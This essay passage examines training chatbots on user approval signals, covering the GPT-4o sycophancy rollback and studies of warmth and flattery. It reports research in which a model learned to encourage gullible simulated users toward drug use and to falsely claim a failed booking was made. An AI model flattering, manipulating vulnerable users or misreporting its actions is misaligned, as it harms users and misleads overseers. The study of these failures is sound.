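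The 16 per cent fall in helpfulness is harder to interpret. The score comes from a preference model trained on hired annotators' choices, and its zero point is arbitrary, so the loss could be large or small. The direction is clear enough, since helpfulness fell further when hearts had more weight.

Users tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so a scorer trained on hearts gives higher scores to replies that end the conversation, while Chai's continuation scorer gave higher scores to replies that kept it going. Both companies treated their signal as a sign of satisfaction, but an agent optimised too far for either one would become tiresome, by ending conversations too soon or by dragging them out.

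### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believed that the combined changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

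A modest change in weights could do this. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that the primary reward scores a frank reply 0.3 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering reply 0.5 points higher. If the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.5, the frank reply leads by 0.05 overall. At a weight of 0.7, it trails by 0.05, and training starts to favour the flattering reply.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in live tests liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None of the checks required for release tested for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update based on the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision. The live tests relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If the training had taught the model to please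 people at the expense of their interests, measures of how pleased they were could hardly have revealed it.

For their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users of the winning version were also more likely to come back daily. The article is more definite about the cause than OpenAI was, reporting that the company's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Neither account describes an otherwise identical version trained without the thumbs reward, so it is unknown how much that reward contributed. The restored version had some of the same fault, since OpenAI's chief executive described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic.

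OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics are good, to add sycophancy tests, to weigh hands-on testing more heavily, and to try some models with volunteers before release. It had said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it focused too much on short-term feedback. It planned to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily and give users more control over the chatbot's personality.

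### Treating susceptible users differently

An average over all users can hide what happens to a few of them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told the model about a temptation such as drug use. Most simulated users rewarded sound advice, but some, whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement to give in.

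When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible in this way, the model learned to encourage them and kept giving everyone else sensible advice. Out of 100 users, giving everyone sound advice would please 98, while encouraging everyone would please only two. A model that can tell the groups apart has an incentive to treat them differently, because it can then please all 100. Average approval would rise only from 98 to 100 per cent, which a company might take for a small, welcome improvement.

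Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to stop the harmful advice, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the data. In another setting, where a booking system failed without the user's knowledge, the agent learned to claim that it had made the booking. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the agent stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking.

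These users were language models given instructions, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated behaviour was unrealistic. The experiment shows that a model can learn in training to identify and exploit a susceptible minority of users, if such users exist and the conversation reveals who they are. It doesn't show how many real users would reward harmful encouragement. Hired raters are harder to exploit in this way, since the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply.

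Evidence from real users is less dramatic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier to search more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that might distort the user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over a moral judgement or a personal decision. All three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

They also looked for signs that the harm had actually occurred. When users appeared to have adopted a false belief, approval was again above average. When users had followed the chatbot's advice against their own values, for example by sending a message it wrote and then regretting it, approval was well below average. Users seem to give lower ratings when they notice the harm. These are correlations, and the data don't show how the same users would have rated a different reply.

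### Approval over weeks

A thumbs-up records what someone thinks just after reading a reply. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested how long such reactions last. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one chatbot that ranged from cold and formal to warm and friendship-seeking, and had them talk to it every weekday for four weeks.

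In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the advantage was 4 points, so a developer who relied on first impressions would have overestimated it almost threefold. People still became more attached to the warmer versions. They were sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The warmer versions had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health.

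Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, who discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot or had no chatbot. The topics were ones where uncritical support could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. People found the sycophantic chatbot the most helpful and understanding. Yet those who used it rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent as much time with other people as before, and their emotional well-being did not differ.

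The loss is small and concerns how people felt about their social lives rather than what they did. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found a more direct harm. People who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the conflict, although they rated the model's replies more highly, trusted it more and were more likely to use it again.

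### The case for learning from users

Users know things that hired raters do not, such as what they meant by a question, whether the code ran and whether the recipe worked. Han and colleagues argue that annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of the people the product is for. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong.

Complaints may be more informative than praise. On Chai's app, 84 per cent of ratings were four stars. A scorer trained to recognise four-star replies lengthened conversations by only 1.2 per cent, while one trained to avoid replies with one or two stars lengthened them by 9.8 per cent. But people also complain about things they need to hear. Meta's scorer penalised some justified refusals, and Williams and colleagues' booking agent learned to lie because simulated users disliked hearing about a booking error.

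Mild flattery may also do less harm than its critics fear. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people tasks such as investing money or forecasting share prices. They asked participants which way they were leaning before some of them consulted a chatbot. The chatbot offered 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who consulted it moved away from their initial leanings on average, and did better on tasks with a correct answer. Participants found a more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable.

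That last result seems to conflict with another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which 54.6 per cent of 500 people chose the sycophantic chatbot over a neutral and a challenging one. But the comparisons differ, because Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot, already somewhat sycophantic, with a more extreme version, while Ibrahim and colleagues had removed validating language from their neutral one. In Kirk and colleagues' trial too, moderately warm versions were more popular than either extreme. People may well want some validation but not the maximum. If so, training on approval would stop at the amount they like, which may not be what is good for them.

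Another objection, on principle, is that adults can decide for themselves what is good for them, and a company that overrules them is being paternalistic. Someone who enjoys an hour with a fictional character has not made a mistake. When OpenAI introduced a less validating model in August 2025, some users told the company they felt they had lost a friend. But a company can distinguish approval from benefit without overruling anyone. If someone approves of a message on Monday and regrets sending it on Tuesday, both judgements are their own, and the second is better informed. The objection is weakest when users have come to believe something false, because they do not know what they are approving.

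### Better predictions or a different target

A more accurate scorer would help if the agent is exploiting errors in the scorer's predictions of how users react. The goodbyes from Meta's agent may be such a case. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive a heart, but perhaps users were reacting to the pleasant conversation before the goodbye. If so, they would not give a heart to a goodbye sent in answer to gibberish, and adding examples of goodbyes that received no heart would correct the scorer. Han and colleagues do not report how users reacted to goodbyes sent in answer to gibberish. If users did give them hearts, the scorer's predictions were correct, and the problem is the use of hearts as the target.

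A more accurate scorer makes the problem worse when hooks and flattery really do get the reaction it predicts. Hooks keep people typing, so a scorer that is good at predicting whether users will continue should rate them highly. Irvine and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. Similarly, a scorer that predicted each person's thumbs-up more accurately would give an agent a clearer signal about whom to flatter.

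Collecting the user's judgement later would catch some of these failures. A user who praises a false booking confirmation will change their mind on reaching the airport and finding no booking, and checking the booking system would show at once that the confirmation was false. But a user can keep a false belief however long the delay, so correcting it takes evidence from outside the conversation.

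Retention is a later signal than a thumbs-up, but it can reward dependence. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, for every 23 people given a warmer chatbot rather than a colder one, one more person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. That person would count as a success in a retention figure. If users are offered a choice of personalities, as OpenAI proposed, the target is still their immediate preference. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, those who chose the sycophantic chatbot mostly said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful.

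Measuring benefit directly is slow and expensive. The trials described here took three or four weeks and well over a thousand people to detect small effects, and their results cannot be attributed to individual replies. Such trials are more practical for choosing between finished versions of a chatbot, or for deciding how much weight to give thumbs-ups, than for scoring each reply during training.
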